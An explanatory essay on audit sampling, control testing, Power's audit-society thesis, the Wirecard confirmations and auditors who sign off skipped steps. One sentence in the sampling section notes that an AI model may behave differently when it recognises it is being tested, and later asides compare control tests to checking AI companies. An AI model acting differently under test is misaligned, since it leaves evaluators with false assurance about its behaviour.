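Random selection takes more effort than picking whatever is within reach. Suppose 2,000 of Marlow's 90,000 invoices are in a branch office whose manager has falsified all of them. A random sample of 299 would include at least one falsified invoice 99.9 per cent of the time. A junior who takes 299 invoices in no particular pattern from the cabinets at head office will find none. Auditors call this haphazard selection, and both standards allow it. But an auditor who selects this way does not know each item's chance of selection, so she cannot calculate a bound.

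As with the stock list, even a perfect random sample cannot reveal items missing from the list it comes from. Suppose Marlow leaves £300,000 of suppliers' invoices out of its records, so its debts are too low and its profit too high. The PCAOB tells auditors to sample from a source that would include the missing items, such as payments made after the year end. A payment in February for tiles that arrived in December should match a debt in the December accounts. This test misses the invoices if Marlow delays paying them until the auditors have left, so Nadia might also sample from the warehouse's delivery records. IAASA requires auditors to obtain some evidence that the population they sample from is complete.

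The next difficulty is recognising an error. If Nadia notices only half of the wrong invoices she examines, the chance that she finds nothing becomes (1 − p/2)^n, and 299 apparently clean items bound the error rate at 2 per cent instead of 1. If a forger is good enough that she notices none, the sample puts no limit on the error rate. She must also decide beforehand what counts as an error. In IAASA's example, an auditor asks customers to confirm what they owe, and one customer's records differ from the company's, though neither is wrong, because the customer has posted a payment that the company has not yet received.

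Sampling risk is the risk that an unlucky sample misleads an auditor, and non-sampling risk is the risk of a wrong conclusion for any other reason. A larger sample reduces only sampling risk. With software, Nadia could eliminate sampling risk by comparing all 90,000 invoices with the ledger, but she would still miss false invoices that match false ledger entries. The PCAOB considers that good planning, supervision and firm-wide quality control can make non-sampling risk negligible. PCAOB's *AU350 fn11* records that the appendix to an earlier American standard assumed it was negligible. Both positions are optimistic, given how many auditors have admitted in surveys to signing off steps they had skipped. If a junior initials 299 invoices but has looked at only 100, nobody reading the file would know that the true bound is about 3 per cent.

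Finally, people at the company may respond to the sampling. If Marlow's sales director has noticed that the auditors always examine invoices above £50,000, he may split a false sale of £240,000 into forty invoices of £6,000. The fraud would still be material, but a random sample of 299 invoices would have only about a 12 per cent chance of including any of the forty. Staff may also react after the selection. If Nadia sends Marlow a list of sixty invoices on Monday and collects the delivery notes on Thursday, the staff have three days to write any that are missing. If they do, all sixty invoices will have delivery notes, and Nadia will learn nothing about the other 89,940. Testers who count clean runs of an AI model also assume that testing doesn't change the behaviour they are measuring, but the model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

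### Risks that rise together

Multiplying the three risks in the audit risk formula is valid even when the risks are related, provided that each is conditional on the one before. Control risk has to be the chance that controls fail when there is a misstatement, and detection risk the chance that the tests fail when the controls have already failed. Many people object to the formula because the multiplication seems to treat the risks as independent. That objection applies when an auditor estimates each risk as though it were unrelated to the others.

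A dishonest finance director, for example, can raise all three risks at once by misstating a figure, overriding the controls and giving the auditor forged papers. Suppose one company in ten has such a director and its risks are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, while the risks at each of the other nine are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. An auditor who averages each risk over the ten companies gets 0.36, 0.27 and 0.26, which multiply to an audit risk of about 2.5 per cent. Multiplying the three risks for each company first and then averaging the results gives the true figure, about 7.6 per cent. The auditor's estimate is about a third of the true risk, most of which comes from the company with the dishonest director.

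One piece of evidence can also support more than one conclusion. Srivastava (1996), in *An Expert System Approach to Audit Planning and Evaluation*, objects that the American standard of 1983 treated audit evidence as having a simple structure, when in general it forms a network. A bank statement might support both Marlow's cash balance and the claim that its customers have paid. If the statement is false, Nadia loses that support for both conclusions. An auditor who counts the statement separately for each conclusion will mistakenly think she has two independent reasons for comfort.

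### No evidence and evidence of error

Reading the formula as ordinary probability creates a further problem. Nadia set inherent risk at 1 to be cautious, because she had no evidence about the invoices yet. As a probability, an inherent risk of 1 means that the invoices would certainly be misstated without controls, which no auditor means by a cautious estimate. If control risk were also 1, the accounts would certainly be misstated, even if she found 299 clean invoices.

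According to *The Belief-Function Approach to Aggregating Audit Evidence*, the statistician Glenn Shafer and the accounting scholar Rajendra Srivastava argued in 1990 that probability cannot fully describe the uncertainty in audit evidence. They proposed using belief functions instead. In ordinary probability, a 30 per cent chance that an account is sound implies a 70 per cent chance that it is misstated. With belief functions, an auditor can assign 0.3 to "sound", nothing to "misstated", and leave the other 0.7 uncommitted because her evidence doesn't point either way. The plausibility of misstatement is everything she has not assigned to "sound", here 0.7.

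| What the auditor has | Support for "sound" | Support for "misstated" | Uncommitted | Plausibility of misstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No records, because they burned | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Proof that Marlow hid a subsidiary's debts | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Good controls and a clean sample | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Misstatement is fully plausible both when a company's records have burned and when the auditor has proof of hidden debts, but she has evidence of misstatement only in the second case. The first case corresponds to a disclaimer of opinion and the second to an adverse opinion. A single probability of misstatement can blur this difference.

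*Audit Risk Formula with Mixed Evidence* describes how Srivastava and Shafer reinterpreted the audit risk formula in this way, treating each risk as a plausibility. In Nadia's case, an inherent risk of 1 now means that she has no evidence about the invoices before considering controls. Her evidence about controls gives 0.5 to "sound" and leaves 0.5 uncommitted, and her 230 clean invoices give 0.9 and leave 0.1. Multiplying the uncommitted parts gives 0.05, the same figure as before, but it is now the share of belief that her evidence has not yet committed to "sound" rather than the probability of an error.

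Belief functions do not by themselves solve the problem of related risks, because the basic rule for combining them assumes independent items of evidence. The auditor still has to work out which items depend on the same person or document, and judge whether her evidence about controls is worth 0.5 or 0.3. She could also convey thin evidence with ordinary probability by giving a range instead of a single figure. Belief functions are most useful as a check on language, because an auditor who reports "high risk" may mean either that she suspects an error or that she has not looked yet.

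### How auditing became statistical

Auditors tested parts of the records long before they used probability theory to justify the practice. Willie Hackett and Sybil Mobley, in Stettler's *Auditing Symposium III* (1976), report that audits between 1850 and 1905 usually involved fairly complete reviews of a company's transactions. As companies grew and improved their bookkeeping, auditors turned to testing a selection, but they seldom decided how much to test by assessing the company's controls.

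Toh's *The Changing Constellations* traces the statistical ideas behind audit sampling to a 1933 paper in which Carman tried to quantify the risk that an audit test would miss a fraud. Few auditors took an interest until after the Second World War, during which inspectors had used sampling to check munitions. Kenneth Stringer, of the American firm Haskins & Sells, then gave the firm's auditors a case study and asked them to choose sample sizes. The partners were "shocked and dismayed" at how much the answers differed.

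Stringer worked with Frederick Stephan, a statistician at Princeton, on a plan that suited accounts better than the factory methods did. According to Tucker (1994), the firm adopted the plan in 1962, and it became the forerunner of monetary unit sampling. In *Toward Standards for Statistical Sampling*, Stringer recalled becoming convinced in 1954 that statistical sampling was the most rational method available. The firm's auditors had disagreed widely over one case, so they needed a better method than unaided judgement.

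According to Maltby and Chandler, in *Auditing*, the British accounting scholar Michael Power argued in 1992 that auditors had been testing selectively for about thirty years before their textbooks discussed it. He said the textbooks then presented scientific sampling to rationalise what auditors already did and "to invest auditing with a new scientific authority". In 1993 Carpenter and Dirsmith similarly described statistical sampling as partly a social phenomenon, which helped the profession to change and control its body of knowledge. Power added in 1994 that auditors tend to be "invulnerable to their own failure". Maltby and Chandler connect this to the demand for audits, which continues even when a particular audit falls short.

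Some of the historical evidence supports Power. Tucker and Lordi (1997), in *Early efforts of the U.S. public accounting profession*, found that some accountants doubted they could defend traditional sampling in court against a statistician, and that legal opinions played a key part in the profession's acceptance of the new methods. Practice also lagged well behind the textbooks. Toh notes that statistical sampling gained ground only in the 1980s, and mainly in larger firms. Gilbertson and Herron, in *Audit Sampling Methods And Juror Negligence Awards*, cite several studies that found it had nearly disappeared from practice. That may have changed again, because Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, point to new American rules and inspections that could have altered how the largest firms sample.

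But the history is not settled. Power held that early testing was not really sampling, because auditors had no idea of choosing items to represent the whole. Matthews disputed this in 2006, arguing that "testing" and "sampling" differed only in name. If so, the textbooks may have refined an existing idea more than they made an old habit look respectable. Tucker and Lordi also found motives besides fear of the courts, including dissatisfaction with the traditional approach and the success of statistical sampling in other fields.

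Power may be right about the motives, but sixty clean items from a proper random sample bound the error rate at 4.9 per cent whether the auditor wants to find the truth or to impress a judge. But if sampling gives auditors scientific authority, they can benefit from it without sampling properly. Only a random sample supports the 4.9 per cent figure, yet a file with sixty ticked invoices looks much the same whether a computer chose them at random or a junior took them from the nearest cabinet.

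A defensive motive can also improve a method. Stringer objected to one of the existing sampling methods because it assumed that errors followed a normal distribution, the bell curve, when errors in accounts are usually rare. The assumption was unsound, and Toh reports that Stringer worried about critics calling expert statisticians to attack it in court.

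## Checking controls instead of the activity itself

Under the audit risk formula, Nadia needed to check far fewer invoices once she assumed that Marlow's own controls would catch most errors. She has to test the controls to justify that assumption. Much of what she then knows about the invoices comes from records showing that somebody at Marlow checked them.

### How a systems audit works

A systems audit starts with a procedure that the organisation has written for itself. Before an invoice goes out at Marlow, the sales ledger supervisor compares it with the customer's order and the signed delivery note. If the quantities or prices differ, she sends it back to the clerk. If they agree, she clicks a box on screen that adds her initials as the record that she followed the procedure.

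Nadia reads the procedure and judges whether it would catch the errors she worries about if people followed it. She traces one invoice from order to ledger to check that the steps exist in practice. Then she picks sixty invoices at random and looks for the initials. Any invoice without initials counts as a failure of the control and the rest pass, whether or not the invoices themselves are correct.

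Checking controls takes much less time than checking invoices directly. To check an invoice properly, Nadia has to find the order, the delivery note, the price list and the customer's payment, which might take twenty minutes. Looking for initials takes about one minute. If inherent risk is 0.5 and she gives Marlow's controls no credit, she would have to check 230 invoices, which would take 77 hours. If she sets control risk at 0.2, she would have to check only 69, which would take 23 hours, plus perhaps a day and a half to learn the procedure and test the initials. Auditors can also use this method for activities that an outsider could hardly inspect directly. For example, an auditor cannot diagnose a hospital's patients again, but can find out whether the hospital reviews its deaths.

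Finding initials on all sixty sampled invoices lets the auditor limit the likely share of invoices that lack initials, but not the share that are wrong. Suppose Marlow's clerks make mistakes on 2 per cent of invoices, or 1,800 a year. If the supervisor catches nine in ten of these, 180 wrong invoices reach customers. If she clicks the box without looking, all 1,800 do, and the invoices carry the same initials in both cases.

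A control that works can still be better evidence than a sample, because it covers invoices that no auditor will see. If Marlow's software blocked any invoice that did not match a delivery note, Nadia could confirm that the rule worked and that nobody had changed the program during the year. That would give her good evidence about all 90,000 invoices.

### Control of control

Michael Power calls this kind of auditing the "control of control". The auditor inspects "the auditee's own system for self-monitoring" instead of the activity that the system checks (Power, 1994, quoted in Maltby, 2007, *There is no such thing as audit society*).

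He calls the property that makes this possible auditability, being arranged so that an auditor has something to verify. If Marlow's warehouse used to telephone the office with each day's deliveries, its invoices may have been accurate, but an auditor arriving months later would have had no record to test. Delivery notes and initials make the invoicing auditable, whether or not they make it more accurate.

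Power developed these ideas in *The Audit Explosion* (1994) and *The Audit Society* (1997). He was writing mainly about Britain, where governments from the 1980s gave hospitals, schools and other public bodies more freedom to manage themselves but still wanted control from the centre. Cumming (2014), in *‘The Audit Society’ in action*, a doctoral thesis on the Scottish health service, sets out his case and the responses to it. The core of the argument has four premises:

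1. An auditor can verify only what offers something to verify.
2. Organisations that expect scrutiny therefore build records and measures that an auditor could verify.
3. Those records and measures can drift away from the work.
4. The audit then confirms the records, and outsiders take comfort about the work.

Auditors need something to check, but it doesn't have to be the organisation's paperwork. When Nadia counts tiles in a warehouse, she creates her own evidence. The argument is strong because of what organisations do when an auditor would rather read a file than count.

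### Records built for an auditor

One of Power's examples is quality management. To be certified under a quality-management standard such as ISO 9001, a factory has to document its processes, keep records of following them and review the results. The certifier examines that system, so a factory could in principle hold the certificate while reliably making mediocre tiles, as long as they met its own specification. Cumming reports that Power later thought the focus on auditable systems had probably begun in quality assurance rather than financial auditing.

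Maltby objects that standards have other uses, such as separating safe electrical goods from ones that electrocute people. That is a fair answer to any general claim that standards exist so that audits can take place. It works less well against the quality-management example, because a laboratory that tests a kettle examines the product, while the certifier examines the factory's account of its own controls.

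Power's other example is the national assessment of university research in Britain. He wrote that a department's performance in such a scheme is "reduced to the possibility of being audited". Good research doesn't count if it leaves nothing an assessor can grade.

But an organisation may build measures for reasons that have little to do with auditors. For *In Search of the Audit Society*, Bowerman, Raby and Humphrey (2000) interviewed auditors, inspectors and the people they examined in health care, policing and schools. They concluded that auditing was one part of a wider "performance measurement society", in which inspection and self-assessment were also growing. Humphrey and Owen (2000), in *Debating the ‘Power’ of Audit*, also questioned what Power meant by auditability and how it related to measurement. According to Cumming, they argued that governments wanted performance they could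 measure, and that often nobody audited the resulting figures. In 1998, for example, the British government agreed measurable targets with each spending department, but no auditor checked whether the departments had met them.

Power replied that being auditable is different from being audited. He is concerned with whether a measure was designed to be verifiable, not whether anyone verified it. Cumming agrees and adds that most performance measures in public services came with some independent way to check them.

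The reply saves the premise but makes it hard to test. If audited and unaudited measures both support Power's argument, counting how many are audited cannot test it. A test would need evidence of motives, such as minutes showing that a hospital chose to report waiting times instead of recoveries because an auditor could check the waiting times. Without such evidence, a simple wish to measure explains the unaudited targets at least as well as a wish to be auditable does.

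### How records and work come apart

Power describes two extremes. In "decoupling", the auditable system becomes separate from the real work, which carries on much as before. A hospital's files then mislead because they describe things its doctors do not do. In "colonization", the values of the audit spread into the work and change it. The files may then describe exactly what the doctors do, but they still mislead because the doctors now spend their time on whatever gets counted.

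Field studies have found some of this, but less than the argument might suggest. Among the studies Cumming reviews, McGivern and Ferlie (2007) found that hospital consultants adopted the language and forms of appraisal without changing their clinical practice, a clear case of decoupling. Arnaboldi and Lapsley (2008) studied Scottish councils under "Best Value", which required continuous improvement. The councils had set up teams to coordinate their response to the audit, which looks like a first step towards decoupling, but the researchers saw little sign that managers were doing only the minimum to satisfy auditors. Managers did often believe that they spent more time making themselves auditable than doing their jobs, which is a real burden that an organisation can face even when all its records are true.

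Cumming's own case is more serious. Significant gaming of waiting times came to light at NHS Lothian, the health board for the Edinburgh area, in a system that had run largely on trust. The figures had been improving on paper, and the government had to persuade the public that improvements reported elsewhere in Scotland were real.

The premise is only that records *can* drift, and these cases are enough to support it. A claim about a whole society requires evidence of how often they drift, and a handful of case studies, some of which found little drift, does not establish a rate.

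### When an audit contradicts the records

The NHS Lothian case complicates the last step of the argument. In 2012, an outside review by the accounting firm PwC helped to expose the records instead of confirming them, and turned a local problem into a national crisis. Cumming also found that the government afterwards drew on the "ritual appeal" of audit to restore public confidence.

Maltby's second counterexample is a 1997 Ernst & Young audit that disclosed lethal dangers to Nike's workers in Vietnam. Maltby cites it as proof that even environmental audits that companies commission and pay for can produce unwelcome results. The audit's findings also reached the newspapers, whereas Power had argued that the public mostly gets the appearance of an audit and doesn't see its substance.

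Both cases count against Power's premise as a statement about auditing in general, but they don't refute it if it concerns only auditors who stay inside the organisation's own records. There is also a more favourable way to read the control of control. *Speaking softly without big sticks* (2003) suggests that public audit bodies could act as "meta-regulators", steering the capacity of public organisations to regulate their own finances, even though the auditors have few sanctions. Because a supervisor is there every day and an auditor visits once a year, the auditor may do more good by improving the supervisor's checking than by finding a few wrong invoices. This works only if the auditor can tell whether the supervisor is checking anything.

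### The dispute over scale and causes

Critics also doubted that auditing had expanded as much as Power believed, or for the reasons he gave. Maltby complains that he declined to define "audit", which let him treat financial, medical, environmental and many other audits as one phenomenon and count every new use of the word as further evidence. She cites a 2004 study of public management in eight countries, in which Hood and colleagues found that the role of audit had not increased dramatically and had even declined. They suggested that the audit explosion was a textbook case of "selection on the dependent variable", meaning that Power had picked his cases because they showed the effect he was looking for. Nadia would make the same mistake if she estimated Marlow's error rate using only the invoices customers had complained about.

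Power had presented company auditing as the model that spread to the public sector. Maltby replies that the English Exchequer had a powerful audit by the late twelfth century, along with seals, sampling and the division of duties, long before there were company shareholders to reassure. Cumming reports Humphrey and Owen's point that audit fees fell in the 1990s and some firms were renaming their audit work "assurance", which hardly suggests a dominant profession. Humphrey and Owen also thought Power had neglected the supply side, where accountants were ready to redefine themselves to meet the new demand for checking.

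Power partly conceded several of these points. By 2003 he accepted that he had probably overstated financial auditing as the source of the change and paid too little attention to the professionals who supplied it. He also accepted that the evidence of harm was far from complete, and wrote that the hypothesis was most interesting just where "systematic evidence may be most limited and problematic". In his 2008 reply to Maltby, he defended the lack of a systematic survey by saying that he had been building a theory.

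Maltby had also accused Power of speaking for professionals who resented being made accountable, whom she called a "stifled chorus of fury". Cumming finds this unfair, since Power rejected any return to untouchable professional privilege and favoured making public services more transparent. She concludes that his thesis survived Maltby's attack, which may be too generous. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) himself takes up three weaknesses that critics had raised: the concentration on Britain, the tendency to sample on the dependent variable, and the lack of a theory of how audit's effects persist. A theorist can reasonably propose a mechanism before anyone has counted cases, but needs those counts to say how common it is.

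### The audit trail as a habit of mind

In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (*Academy of Management Review*, 2019), Power examined the missing mechanism. He wanted to explain why people keep producing records that they themselves think crude, and even extend them to new parts of their work without anyone requiring it.

Power's answer begins with the audit trail, the chain of documents that an auditor can follow in either direction between a figure in the accounts and the original transaction. Staff first turn what they do into simple, standard records, which he calls "primary traces". The organisation then combines these into an account of its performance. At Marlow, the supervisor's initials are traces, and a monthly report that she has checked every invoice is the account. Over time, producing traces changes what people notice and want.

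Power illustrates this with a stylised story about a university researcher. A chief executive emails to thank her for research that helped him change how he manages his company. She is pleased and thinks little more about it. Then her university has to report the effect of its research on the outside world. She regards the exercise as crude, but her dean presses her for a case study, and the email becomes evidence. The case study earns the top score, colleagues start asking her advice, and she becomes known as an "impactful" researcher. Eventually she no longer needs to be pressed, and she and the people she advises look for such emails and edit them to be ready for inspection.

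Throughout, she resists a measure that leaves out most of what she values, but she is also attracted to seeing her work in a form that other people recognise. As making traces becomes routine, the attraction tends to grow and the resistance to weaken. In the middle stage, people typically try to make the measures less bad instead of rejecting them. The process can stall, particularly where people seldom make the records or already have an established competing system.

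If Power's model is right, it partly answers Bowerman and colleagues, because people who have acquired the habit will build auditable records even where no auditor is coming. But Power supports the model with a story he calls "not entirely fictional" rather than a comparison of organisations. He also doesn't treat the habit as simply a corruption, since an organisation may pay little attention to a value such as diversity or sustainability until someone produces a figure for it.

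Power's critique became part of the system it describes. The Research Excellence Framework (REF), which now assesses British university research, includes a case study on the influence of his work. The case study records that his terms had entered policy debates and that a parliamentary report on the banking crisis referred extensively to his evidence. It is much easier to verify citations in a report than to show that banks or auditors behaved differently as a result.

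Power returned to the thesis in 2022, because organisations now produce records very differently. In *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, Power (2022) asks how the thesis should change in response to "surveillance capitalism", the business of collecting data about people's behaviour for profit, and argues that the lines between accounting, security and surveillance are blurring. In *Theorizing the economy of traces*, Power (2022) proposes studying "all manner of traces" and how they shape people and organisations. The change matters for the premise that organisations build their records with auditors in mind. People fill in a form because someone decided they should, but software may log the time of every click as a by-product, and the people clicking may never think about an auditor.

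### Two companies with the same file

Suppose Nadia also audits Calder Tiles, an invented rival of the same size that has copied Marlow's invoicing procedure word for word. At each company, clerks make mistakes on 2 per cent of 90,000 invoices. Marlow's supervisor compares the documents and catches nine mistakes in ten. Calder's supervisor approves the whole week's invoices together on Friday afternoon without opening any.

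| What Nadia does | What she finds at Marlow | What she finds at Calder |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the procedure | A sound design | The same design |
| Looks for initials on sixty invoices | All present | All present |
| Asks the supervisor how she checks | A correct description | A correct description |
| Asks for the invoices the supervisor sent back | About 1,620 in the year | None |
| Reads the software's log of approval times | Approvals throughout each day | 1,800 approvals within minutes every Friday |
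| Repeats the check on 230 invoices | Most likely no errors | Four or five errors, on average |

The first three procedures make up a respectable systems audit, but Nadia cannot use them to tell the companies apart. She can do that with little work by using the list of returned invoices and the log, or by making a rough calculation of workload. Each supervisor has about 360 invoices to check each working day, which would take six hours at a minute each. If Calder's supervisor also runs the payroll, Nadia should question whether the supervisor has time for both.

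Repeating the check herself gives Nadia the most direct evidence about the invoices, but a small sample can miss errors. At Calder, she would have a 30 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong in sixty invoices, and about a 1 per cent chance in 230. But checking 230 invoices takes 77 hours, and she had hoped to avoid that direct testing by relying on the control. A single error also wouldn't prove that a control exists only on paper, since she would have a 37 per cent chance of finding at least one at Marlow.

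The results are harder to interpret if Calder's clerks rarely make mistakes, because even an honest supervisor would have nothing to send back and repeating the check would find no errors. The control is still worthless, since Calder's supervisor would also approve a careless clerk's mistakes. To test the control itself, Nadia has to introduce errors. With the finance director's permission, she could add five wrong invoices to the week's work. Marlow's supervisor would catch at least three of them 99 times in 100, and Calder's would approve all five. Auditors do this more readily with software, by entering dummy transactions, and someone checking safety procedures at an AI company could plant a known failure in the same way. When the control is a person, the director who gives permission could also warn her about the test.

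Calder can adapt to the other tests too. If Nadia asks for returned invoices every year, the supervisor can start returning a few at random each week, creating another record made for the auditor. Customer complaints are harder to arrange, so Nadia could compare the number of credit notes each company issued after a customer found a mistake. Calder should have about ten times as many as Marlow, although customers who were charged too little may not complain.

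## Trust in the client and trust in the auditor

Nadia could tell Calder from Marlow because she had records that neither supervisor had prepared for her, such as the software's log. For much of the rest of the accounts, she has to take somebody's word. The finance director describes the business, outsiders send letters, juniors report what they tested, and specialists report what an asset is worth. The partner relies on Nadia for most of this, and the shareholders rely on the partner. If a figure passes through five people who are each right 98 per cent of the time, and nobody corrects anybody else, it is still correct when it reaches the shareholders about 90 per cent of the time.

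### What managers put in writing

Near the end of an audit, the managers sign a letter of management representations, which the auditor keeps as evidence. The international standards require the letter to confirm that the managers have met their responsibility for the accounts, recorded all transactions and given the auditor all relevant information. The auditor can also ask for statements on matters that only the managers know. Marlow's directors might write that they intend to keep a warehouse rather than sell it, which affects how the accounts value it. Nadia can compare this with the board minutes and what the directors did after similar statements in the past, but she has to take the intention on trust.

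The standards require the letter but never treat it as sufficient evidence by itself. The auditor must disclaim an opinion if the managers refuse to make the core statements, or if the auditor has serious enough doubts about their integrity. A signed letter is weak evidence that the accounts are right, because honest and dishonest directors would both sign it. The same is true of an AI company's written assurances to an outside evaluator. The letter is more useful if it later proves false, because the director who signed it cannot claim that nobody asked.

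### The money at Wirecard

Auditors usually give more weight to evidence from outsiders than to evidence from the client, but the outsider may depend on the client. Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed that partners in Asia processed payments for it in countries where it had no licence. A trustee supposedly held the proceeds for Wirecard in escrow accounts. In June 2020 Wirecard disclosed that the €1.9 billion in those accounts did not exist, and it collapsed. EY, one of the Big Four, had given it unqualified opinions for a decade.

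EY had nearly uncovered the fraud four years earlier. According to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023), EY wrote to the trustee, Citadelle Corporate Services in Singapore, to confirm balances that Wirecard put at about €150 million. Citadelle's director replied in writing that the firm had held no money for Wirecard or its subsidiaries at the end of 2015. When EY asked Wirecard to clarify, Wirecard's head of accounting answered that the reply covered only "direct cash", not "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow. Citadelle confirmed the €150 million to Wirecard by email the same day, and later to EY.

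In later years the forgery was more organised. A former senior executive, now the chief witness in the Munich criminal trial, told the court that he had made false bank statements and balance confirmations and passed them to Citadelle, which sent them to EY.

| What EY received | Who supplied the content | Was the money there? |
|---|---|---|
| Citadelle's first reply, March 2016 | Citadelle's director | No |
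| The "direct cash" explanation | Wirecard's head of accounting | Yes |
| Citadelle's second reply | Citadelle, after EY had raised the matter with Wirecard | Yes |
| Later confirmations and bank statements, sent by Citadelle | A Wirecard executive, by his own testimony | Yes |
| Paperwork for accounts in the Philippines | Unknown, but the banks called it spurious | Yes |
| Answers from the Philippine banks, June 2020 | The banks | No |

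Wirecard apparently had no hand in the first and last of these, and they were the only two that reported no money.

The first reply deserved far more weight than the second. Suppose a trustee that really held €150 million would mistakenly deny it one time in a hundred, while a trustee that held nothing would accidentally admit it one time in five. The denial is twenty times as likely if the money is missing as if it is there. An auditor who was 99% sure the money was there should now see about a one in six chance that it is missing. The retraction hardly changes this, because a trustee correcting an honest mistake and a trustee covering up an accidental admission would both send one.

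The trustee accounts were supposedly at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, and EY would probably have learned that they did not exist if it had asked OCBC directly. The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* reports that EY did not check with OCBC between 2016 and 2018, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor its trustee had ever had an escrow account there, according to Fortune (2020). Hansrudi Lenz, an accounting professor at Würzburg, told reporters that an auditor needs "full control over the delivery of account confirmation". EY did not have that control over Citadelle's letters, even when they came straight from Singapore, because Wirecard could influence what Citadelle wrote.

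EY has said that Singapore's bank secrecy laws obliged it to rely on the trustee. That may explain why it had no reply from the bank, but it doesn't make the trustee's letter an adequate substitute. EY could have asked Citadelle to authorise OCBC to reply, or asked it to transfer some of the money to a Wirecard account in Germany. If Citadelle had refused both, EY could have issued a qualified opinion or a disclaimer of opinion, which auditors use when they can't get enough evidence.

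EY also argued, more persuasively, that even robust procedures may miss an elaborate fraud involving several parties. When Wirecard claimed that the money had moved to the Philippines, paperwork for the new accounts appeared, so the fraudsters might also have produced a letter in OCBC's name. But they would have found it much harder to control the bank's answer if EY had asked through a contact it had found itself. In the week the scandal broke, Fortune (2020) reported that one of the Philippine banks, when asked, had replied that "we have no relationship with them".

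### Difficult clients and helpful ones

Much of an auditor's evidence comes through junior staff, who ask the client for documents and decide whether the responses are adequate. The client can influence both steps.

The University of Florida's *Uncooperative clients can undermine audit quality, according to new study* describes four studies by Michael Ricci and Dan Rimkus, published in 2025. They looked at clients who answer slowly, hand over disorganised evidence, make themselves unavailable or behave aggressively. Auditors, especially younger ones, rated such clients as riskier but scrutinised them less. In one experiment, experienced client managers who were deliberately misreporting were more likely to be uncooperative. They correctly expected this to deter auditors, even though it looked suspicious.

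Client rudeness has a similar effect. In a survey reported by the DeGroote School of Business, 90 per cent of auditors had experienced negative behaviour from clients and a third had been bullied. Mokhtar, Bauer and Hillison gave 114 experienced auditors a scenario with either a rude client or a civil one. Those with the rude client were less likely to challenge aggressive reporting, unless the researchers had prompted them to cope with the experience. Because these auditors were experienced, junior auditors' nerves can't be the whole explanation.

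In an older experiment, by contrast, 63 Canadian audit partners planned to collect more evidence and charge higher fees after reading about a possible client whose finance chief had a poor reputation, according to the Journal of Accountancy. But they were planning an audit on paper and did not have to face an unpleasant client. The Florida researchers found that auditors shielded from direct contact with uncooperative clients still rated them as riskier and were no longer deterred from investigating. Together, the results suggest that auditors recognise a suspicious client but find it hard to act on the suspicion face to face.

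Pressing clients harder can also make them less cooperative. *Auditor Skepticism and Client Ill Will* reports experiments in which highly sceptical auditors annoyed their clients, who then supplied less evidence and were more likely to recommend changing auditors. A junior who asks Marlow's finance director for a fourth document may get less help than she did with the third.

Friendly clients can also steer an audit. Daoust and Malsch, in *When the client is a former auditor*, interviewed 36 former auditors who now work in companies' accounting departments and deal with the audit team. They know what auditors look for and build their files around it. One said that he ran the pricing and sales tests himself, numbered the supporting documents and left the auditors to verify them and "flip the pages". Another sent the auditors any new type of transaction in advance, so the company could change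 the accounting treatment before the quarter ended and the auditors would have no error to record.

Some went further and taught the auditors how to do their job. Junior auditors asked them the purpose of the tests the juniors were doing, and one interviewee told auditors he had once supervised not to waste time on certain lines of enquiry. Others, when they thought a junior's request was stupid, took it up with the junior's manager. In one case the manager telephoned to apologise.

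Much of this is ordinary efficiency, and none of the interviewees described hiding a misstatement. A well-organised file reduces audit fees, and an experienced accountant may well know a better test than a second-year auditor does. But the same help would serve a dishonest accountant, who needs the auditors to look only at the file he has prepared. As Daoust and Malsch point out, information that a junior never collects doesn't enter the audit file, so her seniors cannot review it. Nadia's manager might see sixty sales invoices with documents attached and not know that Marlow's accountant talked the junior out of looking at the credit notes.

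### Tests that nobody carried out

When a junior initials a working paper to say she has done a step, her seniors mostly take her word for it. Researchers between 1982 and 1991 repeatedly found accountants who admitted signing off steps they had not done, as the survey of the late 1970s had. In 1996 Otley and Pierce found that this behaviour depended on whether auditors thought their time budgets were attainable, not on how much the firm emphasised meeting them. A firm may therefore change little if it only tells its staff to worry less about the budget.

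The practice is now called ghost ticking. Insight Magazine, published by the Illinois CPA Society, reports interviews in which nearly half of the auditors admitted to it and a third knew of others who did it. Gimbar, one of the researchers, calls the project one of the first few to document ghost ticking, though the earlier surveys documented the same conduct under other names. She suggests that staff may tell themselves their work is low risk and won't change the opinion.

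All these figures count people who admit to the practice, so someone who skipped one step in ten years counts the same as someone who skips one every day. If auditors skip one step in 200, a file with 400 steps contains two false entries on average, which may not matter much, but if they skip one in ten, it contains forty. The survey results don't show which case is closer to the truth, and the auditors who skip steps most often have the most reason to deny it.

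A reviewer who repeats some of a junior auditor's tests won't necessarily discover that she skipped them. If the invoices are correct, the reviewer gets the result already in the file, even if the junior never opened them. A log of which documents the junior opened, and for how long, would be better evidence of her work.

### Specialists and the partner

Some figures need an expert, such as an actuary for pension debts or a surveyor for a quarry. Nadia can check the expert's qualifications and the data used in the valuation, and ask whether the main assumptions are reasonable. She usually cannot rebuild the expert's model, so she takes much of the calculation on trust.

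The client often has its own expert, whose work the auditor also has to judge. In an experiment with 69 experienced auditors in Australia, Woodliff (2021) found that an early conversation with this expert led auditors to relax the more contentious approach they might otherwise have taken towards a difficult client. Talking to the expert early is a sensible way to understand a valuation, but it may also make the auditor less willing to argue about the result. One experiment of this size can't show how often that happens in real audits.

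The partner then signs for the whole audit. She can read the file, question the team and ask for more work, as Nadia's partner did over the housebuilder's debt. But she cannot see which questions a junior decided not to ask. Replacing her helps only if the new partner goes back to the evidence. Five different EY partners signed Wirecard's accounts over five years.

### The opinion as testimony

For Marlow's shareholders, the signed opinion is testimony, a statement they accept because of who made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* discusses what reason a hearer has to believe a speaker who could be lying or mistaken. A shareholder faces a harder problem, because she could not judge the auditor's reasons even if she saw them.

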